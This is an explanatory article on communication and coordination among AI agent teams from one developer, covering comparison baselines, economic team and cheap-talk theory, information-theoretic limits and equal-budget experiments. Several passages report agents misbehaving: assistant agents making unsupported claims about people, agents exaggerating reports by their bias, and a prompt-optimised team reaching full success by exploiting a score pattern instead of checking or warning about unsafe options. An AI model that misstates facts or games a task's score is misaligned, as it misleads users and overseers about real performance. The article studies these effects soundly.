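# How AI agents from one developer communicate and coordinate

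## Agents, messages, principals and the right comparison

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work at the same time and whose actions combine into one result. Most of today's agents are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, with tools that let them run code, edit files and send messages. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (Epoch AI, 2025) lists several early cases: a multi-agent team at OpenAI that contributed to the company's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel on one task, and two Anthropic products that spread a request over several copies of Claude. The groups have since grown. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports that many agents working together produced the result OpenAI announced in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem,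 a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

Teams of agents from one developer sometimes beat a single agent and sometimes do much worse, even when all the agents work for the same customer and have no obvious reason to mislead each other. Researchers have studied when each outcome happens, whether messages between agents lose or distort information, and what changes when the agents work for different people. To understand their results, readers need a few definitions and especially need to know what each study compared its team with.

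### Instances, agents and teams

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed by training. To use the model, a computer feeds it a text, called the context, and the model continues that text. An *instance* is one running copy of a model with its own context. Ten instances of one model share the same weights, but if one of them opens a file, the file's contents are not in the other nine contexts until someone or something adds them as text.

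An *agent* is an instance that can take actions over many steps, and a *team* is any group of agents whose actions together produce one outcome. Some definitions are narrower, such as the one in a study of AI "organizations" on Anthropic's alignment blog, which requires agents to have different roles, a common goal and a way to communicate. The looser definition is useful because it also covers agents that have no common goal but still have to fit their bookings into one calendar.

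Agents with the same weights behave similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on the same model came online together to write a computer game. Each had to name its branch (a separate line of work in the code), and 18 of the 30 picked "mvp-game-loop". Such agents can differ only because of their context, the surrounding software and chance in how the model picks its words. This similarity may help one agent predict how another will respond to a fact, but it can't replace a message about a fact that only the other has come across.

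Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, carries over little context from one agent to another by default. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a new team member loads the project's standing instructions and tools and receives a prompt from the lead agent, but not the lead's conversation history. If the lead spent an hour finding out that a test is broken and leaves this out of the prompt, the new agent may spend another hour finding it out again. The exception is what Anthropic calls a forked subagent, which starts with a full copy of the conversation so far, after which the two contexts diverge.

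Teams differ in who directs whom. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an agent that plans a search and then creates others to look for information in parallel. The planner is an *orchestrator*, an agent that hands out subtasks, and each of the others is a *subagent*, which carries out a subtask and reports back. *Peers* have no fixed hierarchy, and a large team of them is a *swarm*. Claude Code's teams fall between these arrangements, with a lead that assigns work and teammates that also message one another directly. According to Anthropic's 2026 account, agents cooperate efficiently when they can use each other as tools, with a clear prompt and a clear response, but have trouble working with long-lived peers that have their own goals.

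### Channels

The simplest channel is the direct message. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* specifies that a message between two sessions contains only text, not the sender's history or files. If the receiving agent is busy, it reads the message between two uses of its tools, sometimes after a good deal more work. If it is idle, it starts a new turn. Depending on the receiver's settings, the software may also hold the message back or drop it.

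On a forum, an agent can reach all the others with one post. Anthropic gave a swarm of 45 agents a shared forum to coordinate a search for software vulnerabilities. In *Agents of Chaos*, each agent had a human owner and its own machine, and could use email and the chat service Discord. People other than the owner could also contact the agent through these channels.

Agents can also communicate through the work itself, without messaging each other directly. Course slides from UT Austin give a simplified version of a method from an Anthropic experiment in which agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Before starting a task, an agent writes its name in a file named after the task and uploads the file to the shared code repository, where the whole team can see who is doing what. If two agents claim the same task, the second upload conflicts with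 the first and the slower agent has to try again. When an agent finishes, it deletes its file.

This complicates any experiment with a "silent" team. Paliskara and colleagues built a simulated clinic in which every patient has an agent, and ran it with and without direct messages. For four of the five models, teams without direct messages did as well as or better than teams with them. But those teams still had the clinic's shared patient notes, so the experiment measured the effect of adding one channel to another, not how agents do with no channel at all.

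### Developer, model and principal

"Agents from one developer" can describe quite different situations. A *principal* is a person or organisation whose instructions an agent acts on, and agents have a *shared principal* when they all serve the same one. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a published document on how the model should behave, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. In that sense, any two Claude agents share Anthropic as a principal, but the user is usually the principal that matters for teamwork. Agents working for two strangers may follow the same general rules without anyone having told either agent to look after the other's user.

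Agents that run on the same model come from the same developer, but one developer's agents can run on different models. A Claude Code user, for example, can ask for teammates on a smaller Claude model than the lead's. Agents that share a model or developer may also work for different principals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, 69 employees each had a Claude agent trade goods for them on a budget of $100. Agents from different developers are also starting to appear together in ordinary workplaces. In a blog version of their paper, Paliskara and colleagues point to Slack channels in which a whole office can work with Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot.

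| | One principal | Several principals |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Same model | Subagents on one user's task | Two users' agents that draw on one computing budget |
| Different models, same developer | A lead on a large model with teammates on a small one | A buyer's agent on a large model and a seller's agent on a small one |
| Different developers | One user's coding agent, with another company's agent to review the code | Colleagues' agents from several companies in one office chat |

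People often confuse these distinctions, but they have different consequences. Agents that share a model are likely to make similar mistakes. A shared principal removes the conflict of interest between users, though a careless principal can still give two agents conflicting instructions. If a study compares copies of Claude working on one user's task with a mixture of models bargaining for several users, it changes the models, the number of principals and the task all at once, so nobody can tell which change produced the difference.

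An orchestrator is not a principal, even though its subagents do what it asks. Claude Code notifies an agent when a message comes from another session rather than the user, and such a message never counts as the user's consent. If an agent lacks permission to delete a database, a teammate's approval doesn't give it that permission.

### What to compare a team with

Suppose a company's website keeps failing, and the cause of each failure is somewhere in the logs of four servers. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The company runs a team of four agents, each of which reads one log and uses a million tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's computing use is usually measured in tokens. The agents exchange messages and name a cause. The company then tries three alternatives to the team on the same 100 failures.

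| Arrangement | Tokens per failure | Correct causes out of 100 | Tokens per correct cause |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Team of four with messages | 4 million | 60 | 6.7 million |
| One agent with all four logs | 1 million | 50 | 2 million |
| One agent with all four logs and the team's budget | 4 million | 70 | 5.7 million |
| Four agents without messages, most common answer wins | 4 million | 35 | 11.4 million |

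Whether the team comes out ahead depends on what it is compared with. It beats the agent that has all the information by ten points, but loses to that agent by ten when both use the same compute. It beats the *independent parallel agents*, which work at the same time and exchange no messages, by 25.

A *single-agent baseline* is one agent that gets the whole task and all the information. It is most useful when a study deliberately divides the information among agents. In one Anthropic experiment, the facts are spread across four agents, and a lone agent receives all of them. If the lone agent nearly always chooses correctly, the task is solvable, and the group's shortfall must come from how it pooled and used the facts. This baseline may not be possible for very large tasks, because the material doesn't fit into one context.

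Giving the team and the single agent equal compute guards against a different mistake, which is crediting coordination for a gain that came from using more tokens. In a 2025 post quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*, Anthropic wrote that multi-agent systems "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". If that is right, a team that beats an agent with a quarter of its token budget may have won because of the extra tokens. Published scores often don't show this difference. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, Meiklejohn (2026) complains that widely used tests built for single agents record whether the answer was right but leave out the overhead of coordination. Where a paper gives no token count, he assumes a high one. Time matters too. One agent working through four million tokens will probably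 take longer than four agents working through a million each, so a customer in a hurry may reasonably pay for the team.

The comparison with independent parallel agents shows what messages add beyond the benefit of running more agents, which can be large on its own. Suppose each agent attempts the whole task and succeeds with probability p, and a reliable test can pick out a correct answer. If the attempts are statistically independent, at least one of n agents succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 30% and four agents, this comes to 76% without any messages. But copies of one model tend to fail together, and if they always did, the figure would stay at 30%, so researchers have to run this baseline rather than calculate it from the formula.

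The comparison also has to keep the task the same. Anthropic's swarm of 45 agents, running on the model Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 software vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million tokens. Independent agents on the same model found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But the swarm could search anywhere, while the independent agents were told to look in the core code of each project. Roughly half of the swarm's finds were outside that core. Excluding those, the swarm found about five per million tokens, and Anthropic judges the two methods comparable. Most of the apparent advantage of coordination came from the freedom to search easier places, which the independent agents could have had too.

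*Worse Together* reports an experiment in which, much as in the invented case, the same team does well by one comparison and badly by another. Agents working for different researchers share a token budget too small for all their jobs, and the score is the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible. With Claude Opus 5, the agents scored 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't, while a single agent acting for all the researchers scored 64%. Messages helped a great deal, but they recovered less than half of what was lost by splitting the work among agents with different users.

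### Where to measure

When a team of agents fails, the fault may lie in what each agent knew, what it said, what the receiver came to believe, or what the team then did. Researchers can observe all of these fairly easily except the receiver's beliefs. For practical purposes, an agent knows what is in its context, which researchers can read in the log. They can also read its messages and check the outcome. To assess what the receiver believes, they can check whether a message reached its context, question it, or infer a belief from its next choice, but each of these is only an indirect measure.

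*Distortion* is any difference between what a sender knew and what it led the receiver to believe, through omission, alteration or false statement. A study can't detect it from the final score alone. In *Worse Together*, Claude Opus 5 acted as judge and compared what personal-assistant agents said about people with the information those agents had. It found at least one unsupported claim in 58% of the episodes with Opus 5 teams. Nobody checked those verdicts against human judgments, so the figure is rough.

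The same assistants often failed to act on accurate messages, which a count of messages sent would not have shown. Groups of users ordered food or booked trips through their own agents, and one user in each group had a particular request, such as a side dish and nothing else. Across four models, the request was sent to the agent placing the order in 94–99% of completed episodes. It was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47–67%, because an agent could check out before reading its messages. The final order met the request in 56–68% of cases where it had arrived in time, and in 19–36% where it hadn't.

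Late delivery doesn't explain every failure, since at least three in ten of the requests that arrived in time still produced no result. In the clinic, the Opus 5 team failed some urgent patients whose facts came in over several calls. In 57% of those failures, the agent in charge had every relevant fact in its context at its last action but didn't make the booking.

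## What theory says about talking before acting

Some teams of agents fail even though together they have all the facts and can send messages. Economists studied this problem long before language models existed, mostly in companies, and worked out the best result any team could achieve under given conditions. Their work helps researchers interpret experiments by distinguishing teams that could have done better from teams limited by their conditions.

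### Agents with the same payoff

In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), the economist Jacob Marschak began with a deliberately simple kind of organisation, which he called a team. The word has a narrower meaning here than in the previous section. All members of Marschak's team have the same payoff, but each knows something different. *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the standard book on the subject, which Marschak wrote with Roy Radner, examines how best to provide information and divide it among people with common interests and common beliefs. Before anyone learns anything, the members agree on a rule for what each of them will do given what it finds out. They choose the set of rules with the highest expected payoff.

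In this example with invented numbers, two agents are deciding whether to release a new version of a company's website. One checks the code and can publish it, and the other checks the database and can convert it to the new format. Each check passes half the time, independently of the other. If both checks pass and both agents act, the company gains 6. If neither agent acts, it gains nothing. In every other case it loses 2.

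Without messages, the agents do best if each acts whenever its own check is fine. They gain 6 a quarter of the time and lose 2 half the time, for an average of 0.5. If each can tell the other its result, they act only when both checks are fine, and the average rises to 1.5, so the messages add 1 per release. If writing and reading them reduces the payoff by more than 1, the agents do better without them.

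If messages take no time or other resources, they can't lower the best result a team with one shared payoff could reach, because the agents can ignore them and act as they would have without them. If the agents can also send as much as they like, they can share everything they know, and each can then decide as a single agent with all the facts would. So when such a team does worse than a single agent with the same facts, either the agents communicated or decided badly, or communicating used up time or other resources.

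Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of this kind in *TeamGym*. They built problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers and computer code, and identified a minimal set of facts that settles each answer. Across eight language models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were spread over several agents than when one model had them all. The problems were solvable, since GPT-5.5 had solved each one at least once when given all the facts. But the agents also worked within token budgets, so the drop may partly reflect the tokens they used for talking, as well as poor execution. Repeating the test with larger budgets would show how much of the loss comes from the limits.

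Communication takes time as well as tokens. According to *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026), Marschak and Radner already analysed delay and the choice between timely and complete information. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (1972), Groves and Radner studied teams whose members must decide before they have finished exchanging messages. The personal assistants that placed an order before reading their messages had this problem, although nothing forced them to hurry.

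"Poor execution" can also sound too harsh. The theory assumes that someone can work out the best set of rules, but Park and colleagues point out that the exact calculation can be intractable. Two agents with good judgement may still settle on mediocre rules because neither can search all the combinations.

### When the sender wants something else

Members of real organisations often have goals of their own. Groves, in *Incentives in Teams*, gives the example of low-level employees in a large organisation whose leaders know too little to monitor them. An agent that asks another user's agent for resources is in a similar position, so the agent receiving the request has reason to doubt what it is told.

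Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that don't directly affect payoffs and don't bind anyone. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a sender can convey through cheap talk when its interests differ somewhat from the receiver's. Their model has one sender, one receiver and one message.

Take an agent that asks a scheduler for a share of a computing budget. The agent knows ω, the share its user's job needs, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The scheduler doesn't know ω and chooses a, the share it grants. It wants to grant exactly what the job needs, so its loss is (a − ω)². The agent wants b more than that, so its loss is (a − ω − b)². The number b is the bias of the sender, here the agent, and both sides know it.

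If b = 0, the agent can state ω exactly and the scheduler can believe it. This is an equilibrium, because neither could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

With b = 0.05, this no longer works. If the scheduler believed every number, an agent that needs 0.40 would ask for 0.45 and get what it wants. A scheduler that expects this would subtract 0.05, so the agent would ask for 0.50, and so on. The agent can still send a vaguer message, such as "a little", "a fair amount" or "a lot", where each phrase stands for an interval of ω. This is an equilibrium if the agent never gains by naming the wrong interval.

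To find the intervals, start with the scheduler's response. If it learns only that ω lies between t₀ and t₁, its best choice is the midpoint, (t₀ + t₁)/2, because every value in between is equally likely. Now take an agent whose ω falls exactly on t₁, the cut-off between one interval and the next. It must be indifferent between the two messages, or else agents slightly to one side of the cut-off would switch. Its ideal grant, t₁ + b, therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints:

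t₁ + b = ½ × [(t₀ + t₁)/2 + (t₁ + t₂)/2]

Multiplying both sides by 4 and rearranging gives

t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one before it by 4b, or 0.2 when b = 0.05. If there are three intervals and the first has length ℓ, the lengths ℓ, ℓ + 0.2 and ℓ + 0.4 must add up to 1. This gives ℓ = 0.4/3, or about 0.133, so the cut-offs are at about 0.133 and 0.467, and the scheduler grants 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. Four intervals would add up to 4ℓ + 1.2, which equals 1 only if ℓ is negative, so the agent can convey at most three intervals.

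The second cut-off is easy to check. An agent that needs 0.467 would ideally get 0.517, and the grants of 0.300 and 0.733 are both about 0.217 away from that.

The intervals get longer towards the top because the agent has a reason to overstate its needs. A very small request goes against the agent's interest, so the scheduler can take it almost at face value, but a large request is much less informative.

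The same calculation works for any bias b. With N intervals, the first has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N, so N must be small enough to keep this length positive. The scheduler's average loss is the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12.

| Sender's bias b | Most intervals possible | Scheduler's average loss |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | No limit (full disclosure) | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
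| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |

The agent loses from this vagueness too. At b = 0.05 its average loss is 0.018, but it would be only 0.0025 if the agent could commit to telling the truth and the scheduler knew this. So an agent that can't lie, or whose claims the receiver can check, may serve its own user better than one free to exaggerate.

The table gives the most informative equilibrium, but others exist. In one, which economists call babbling, the sender's messages are unrelated to what it knows and the receiver ignores them. In Crawford and Sobel's example, babbling is the only equilibrium if the bias is 0.25 or more, but not if it is smaller. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) therefore overgeneralizes in describing babbling as the only outcome that classical theory predicts when incentives diverge.

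Cheap talk can even make cooperation possible where there would otherwise be none. In *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, Dean (2017) describes villagers who each decide whether to hunt. Everyone gains 1 if all of them hunt, and otherwise the hunt yields nothing. Each villager has a private cost of hunting, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to slightly above 1. Without talking, nobody hunts. Villagers with costs above 1 never hunt, so those with costs just below 1 can't count on the others and stay home too. That gives villagers with somewhat lower costs a reason to stay home, and so on down to zero. But if everyone first announces "yes" or "no", a villager can safely say "yes" whenever its cost is at most 1 and then hunt only if all said "yes". Two villagers with costs of up to 1.1 then hunt together 83% of the time.

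The limit of three intervals also depends on the channel. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, proved that a small chance of error in transmission can improve communication for almost every level of bias. They trace the idea to an example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which the sender uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. If no pigeon comes, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this uncertainty makes the sender willing to reveal something it would have withheld over a reliable channel. Other economists found that several rounds of talk can also help, so agents that converse back and forth could do better than the table shows.

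Language models don't seem to play this equilibrium unless prompted to. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the sender's role and told them the state, the bias and the payoffs. The models typically reported the true value plus their bias. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The pooled results exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often. Telling the models to maximise their payoff rather than to be honest made hardly any difference.

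Such a message contains a false number, but a receiver who knows the bias, b, can subtract it and recover the truth. A receiver that takes the number literally will be wrong by b every time. The receiver in this experiment was a statistical procedure fitted to the messages, and it learned to subtract the bias. Vagueness gains a sender nothing against such a receiver, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would do if they had a reason to be vague. Some of the models could have sent vague messages. When the researchers revealed the number of intervals in the equilibrium, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages.

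### What a message can hold

Even agents with no reason to mislead each other usually pass on a summary of what they have read. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C the context of an agent that has everything relevant, and M a message that the agent writes from C. *Mutual information*, written I(Y; C), measures how much C reduces uncertainty about Y on average. The *data-processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, states that

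I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

A message made from a context can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. Suppose a website failure has four equally likely causes, two in the network and two in the disks, and the log shows which one occurred. Identifying the cause takes two bits of information, and the log contains both. The message "it's a network fault" contains only one, so someone who reads the message without the log has to guess between two causes and will be right half the time.

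Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply this to teams that divide up a question one agent could handle alone. They prove that the best possible error rate from C is never higher than the best possible error rate from M. This is because an agent with C could write M to itself and apply whatever rule a second agent uses to get from M to an answer. It would then make as many mistakes as the second agent, and it might make fewer with a rule that uses the rest of C. In their experiments with equal budgets for thinking, the single agent mostly matched or beat the teams.

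But this result applies only if one agent has all of C. If four agents read one server log each, the first may well learn something from the second's message that isn't in its own log. An agent with all four logs would still do at least as well in theory. If the logs don't fit into one context, or belong to users who won't share them, no agent can have all four, and the inequality is no reason to avoid messages. It also doesn't apply when a teammate runs a new test and reports the outcome, which was never in C.

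The argument also assumes that the agent uses its context perfectly. Language models tend to overlook or confuse things in long or messy texts, so an agent may in effect be working with a degraded version of C. The inequality still allows a good message, written from a careful reading of part of C, to contain more information than this degraded version.

To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the text in several ways and gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,000 tokens of thinking, either as one agent or as a chain of agents. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent did better. At 70%, the chain was clearly better, and the same happened when they masked tokens instead. But when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, which is probably closer to a cluttered context in practice, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. So the exception is real, but its clearest cases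 come from text that few users would give an agent.

Mutual information also doesn't measure the work of getting from the facts to the answer, which is often the reason for using several agents. If the statement of a mathematical problem fully determines the answer, the message "the answer is 42" adds no information in this sense, yet it could save the reader a week of work.

### Why copies gain less from averaging

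Agents with the same facts can still do better than a single agent by pooling their estimates, because some of their errors cancel out. They gain less when they make the same errors.

Suppose n agents each estimate a number, such as how many hours a repair will take. Each estimate has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing the sum by n turns it into the mean and divides the variance by n²:

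Variance of the mean = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²]/n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

With five agents and independent errors (r = 0), the variance falls to 0.2s². With r = 0.6, it falls only to 0.68s². The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it shrinks by 55% in the first case and 18% in the second.

| Error correlation r | 1 agent | 5 agents | 20 agents | Unlimited agents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
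| 0 | s² | 0.20s² | 0.05s² | 0 |
| 0.3 | s² | 0.44s² | 0.34s² | 0.30s² |
| 0.6 | s² | 0.68s² | 0.62s² | 0.60s² |
| 0.9 | s² | 0.92s² | 0.91s² | 0.90s² |

Adding agents can't reduce the variance below rs². At r = 0.6, averaging even an unlimited number of copies reduces the variance no more than averaging 1.7 independent agents would. If all the copies also share a bias, for example because the model always underestimates repair times, averaging doesn't reduce that part of the error.

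Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, and counts published by Tran and Kiela give a rough idea of how strongly. They tested a single agent and a chain of agents, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,175 questions. Both were right on 265 questions and both were wrong on 714. The single agent alone was right on 124, and the chain alone on 72. These counts give a correlation of 0.61 between the single agent's results and the chain's, and the correlation for Qwen3 is 0.64.

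Not all of this correlation comes from using the same model, because some questions are hard for everybody and two different models would also tend to fail on them. To find out what a mixed team would gain, researchers would have to calculate the correlation for pairs of different models on the same questions. The answers were also right or wrong rather than numerical estimates, so a vote on them doesn't follow the formula exactly.

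Talking can raise r. If five agents see one another's estimates before making their own, they may drift towards the first number anyone mentioned. If this raises r from 0.3 to 0.6, the variance of their average rises from 0.44s² to 0.68s². This doesn't contradict team theory, because agents with the best possible rules would allow for the copying. But for ordinary agents, it is a good reason to write down estimates before discussing them. Similar thinking can help when agents need to make matching choices without talking, because copies may settle on the same *focal point*, an option that stands out to all of them.

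### Testing the assumptions

Each model makes demanding assumptions about agents, and researchers can check most of them directly.

| Model | What it assumes | Measurements that would test it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Team theory | Agents have one payoff and common beliefs, follow the best joint rules and talk for free | The gap to a lone agent with the same facts, at several message budgets, and agents' choices when private and team payoffs conflict |
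| Cheap talk | The sender maximises its own payoff, and the receiver knows the bias and allows for it | Reports compared with the truth at several levels of bias, and the receiver's actions after each report |
| Data-processing argument | One agent can hold the whole context and uses it perfectly | The same model's accuracy with the full text and with messages written from it, at several text lengths |
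| Averaging formula | All errors have the same variance and the same pairwise correlation | Error correlations within one model and between models, on the same questions |

Park and colleagues add that theories of communication often assume an agent already knows its private facts and can report them. When their own agents had to find their facts in the source documents instead of receiving them directly, the success rate fell by another 19.9 points. Some apparent communication failures may therefore be reading errors, which won't show up in experiments that give agents their facts directly.

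*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests whether agents pursue the team's payoff when helping lowers their own. In the game, an agent can earn a reward on its own task, or give that up and pay a fee to find out which of a teammate's options is unsafe. Malenfant varied the fee and the agent's share of the team's reward, and calculated the share at which a self-interested agent should start to pay. GPT-5.6 Sol started paying within 0.013 of that share on average. Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46% of the cases in which paying reduced its own payoff, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%, though both had answered questions about the payoffs correctly. The assumption that agents share a payoff therefore fits some models better than others, even when their instructions are the same.

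A second result from the same game shows that final scores can be misleading, because agents can succeed without needing to communicate. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the prompt for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and raise the score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of agents that paid for information fell from 51% to 0.3%. The unsafe option had always looked the most valuable, and the new prompt exploited this pattern, so the agents no longer needed to ask or warn each other. Success fell to 12.5% when he broke the link between value and danger, and to zero when he reversed it.

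## Experiments that give one agent and a team the same budget

When researchers try to give one agent and a team the same budget, the single agent usually does about as well as the team or better. The clearest exceptions are tasks with parts that agents can work on separately.

Whether a single agent and a team have equal budgets depends on what the researchers count. Suppose four agents take turns on a question, and each reads the question and all the earlier messages before it starts thinking. If the researchers limit only the tokens used for thinking, the rereading doesn't count toward the budget. If they limit the number of steps, the agents can still write any amount in each step. *MAC-Bench* (2026), a set of 48 business and programming tasks, is stricter. It gives a single agent and a team the same cap, which covers the input and output tokens of every call to the model. Most of the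 larger experiments have looser limits, which affects how to interpret their results.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all with the same prompts and tools. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks and eight of the models on two more sets. With five arrangements each, this makes 260 configurations. A preprint of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025, since revised), describes the teams:

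- Independent: three agents work alone, and the software joins their outputs together.
- Centralised: an orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds.
- Decentralised: three peers debate for three rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the subagents, which can also exchange some messages directly.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
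| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

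The 80.8% gain in the first row is a rise in the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Over all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

Logs of the agents' work help explain the extremes. In a financial task about a merger, three subagents split the research into news and regulation, company filings, and the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent went through its sources one at a time and covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the lookup, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, but only the crafting agent did anything useful, because the lookup takes no time and all the agents can see the inventory.

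The software joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so the loss of 70% doesn't show how such agents would do if a vote or a test picked the best answer. For the same reason, we can't tell from the experiment how much the messages helped the other teams.

It's also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues write that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the centralised team. Because the two succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), the team must have used about three times as many tokens by that measure. If it did, some of the gain in financial analysis may come from the extra tokens, and the losses in Minecraft look even worse.

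### When one agent is already good enough

According to Kim and colleagues, teams tend to stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. A good agent leaves fewer mistakes for its teammates to correct, but they still have to spend tokens on coordination. The threshold comes from an equation fitted to all 260 configurations, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

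0.040 − 0.236 × s

Here s is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression is zero at s = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, adding agents lowers the predicted score.

The equation is weak evidence for such a precise number. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.49). The p-value for the 0.236 rises from 0.004 to 0.105 when the analysis accounts for similarities between results on the same set of tasks. The term that does pass this stricter test only shows that scores are higher on tasks where the single agent does well, which would be true even if teams helped equally on every task.

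A more direct check uses the bug-fixing and command-line tasks, which the researchers added after finding the threshold. The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of these cases. The published scores give the same figure, 15 out of 16, when the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams. But each score comes from only 20 tasks, so at least one of the four teams will often come out ahead by luck. In the nine cases where the single agent scored below 45%, the best team always beat it, but the average of the four teams beat it in only six. Luck also affects the single agent's score, since an agent that happens to do well on 20 tasks will look both capable and hard to improve on.

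The earlier version of the study had 180 configurations and no bug-fixing or command-line tasks. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* reported results ranging from +81% to −70%, with the same threshold of 45%. The range has hardly changed, since both extremes come from the original tasks, but the researchers now claim less. In the original data, coordination overhead rose significantly with the number of tools a task needs (p < 0.001), but with the new tasks included this is no longer significant (p = 0.21). The Decoder quoted the researchers as saying they had found "a quantitatively predictive principle of agentic scaling". In the journal, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

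The equation identified the best arrangement in 87% of configurations left out of the fitting, but it did worse with newer models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on the web research tasks, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best, but a centralised or decentralised team did better each time. The threshold fits these results better. With the best team, the two Gemini models' success rates rose from 36% to 50% and from 34% to 48%, while GPT-5.2's rose only from 45% to 48%.

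### Questions that one agent can hold in full

Many tests of teamwork use questions short enough for every agent to read in full, so no agent needs a message to learn a fact. By the data-processing argument, passing messages can then help a team only if agents use their contexts badly. Tran and Kiela tested this with four models (Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions whose answers require linking several facts.

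They tried five team designs. In the first, a chain, a planner divides the question into steps and each agent passes its result to the next. In the second, agents work on separate subtasks in parallel. In the third, they have roles, such as solver and sceptic. In the fourth, two agents debate. In the fifth, an ensemble, agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer. The table gives each design's accuracy, averaged over the models and question sets.

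| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Chain | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, the models can hardly reason, so Tran and Kiela give little weight to the teams' lead there. With 1,000, the single agent is three points ahead of the best team. With 10,000, three of the team designs nearly match the single agent, but they use far more of their budget than it does. When Qwen3 answered the FRAMES questions, the single agent used 1,307 thinking tokens on average, while the debaters used 4,061 and the ensemble 5,571. Neither team was more accurate than the single agent. The budget also doesn't count the text that agents read, so it understates how many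 tokens teams use.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate beat the standard single agent at every budget. With 5,000 tokens, debate answered 47.0% of the questions correctly and the single agent 41.9%. But when Tran and Kiela told the single agent to weigh several interpretations before answering, it reached 45.5%. So most of the gap came from the single agent ending its reasoning too early, which a different prompt could fix.

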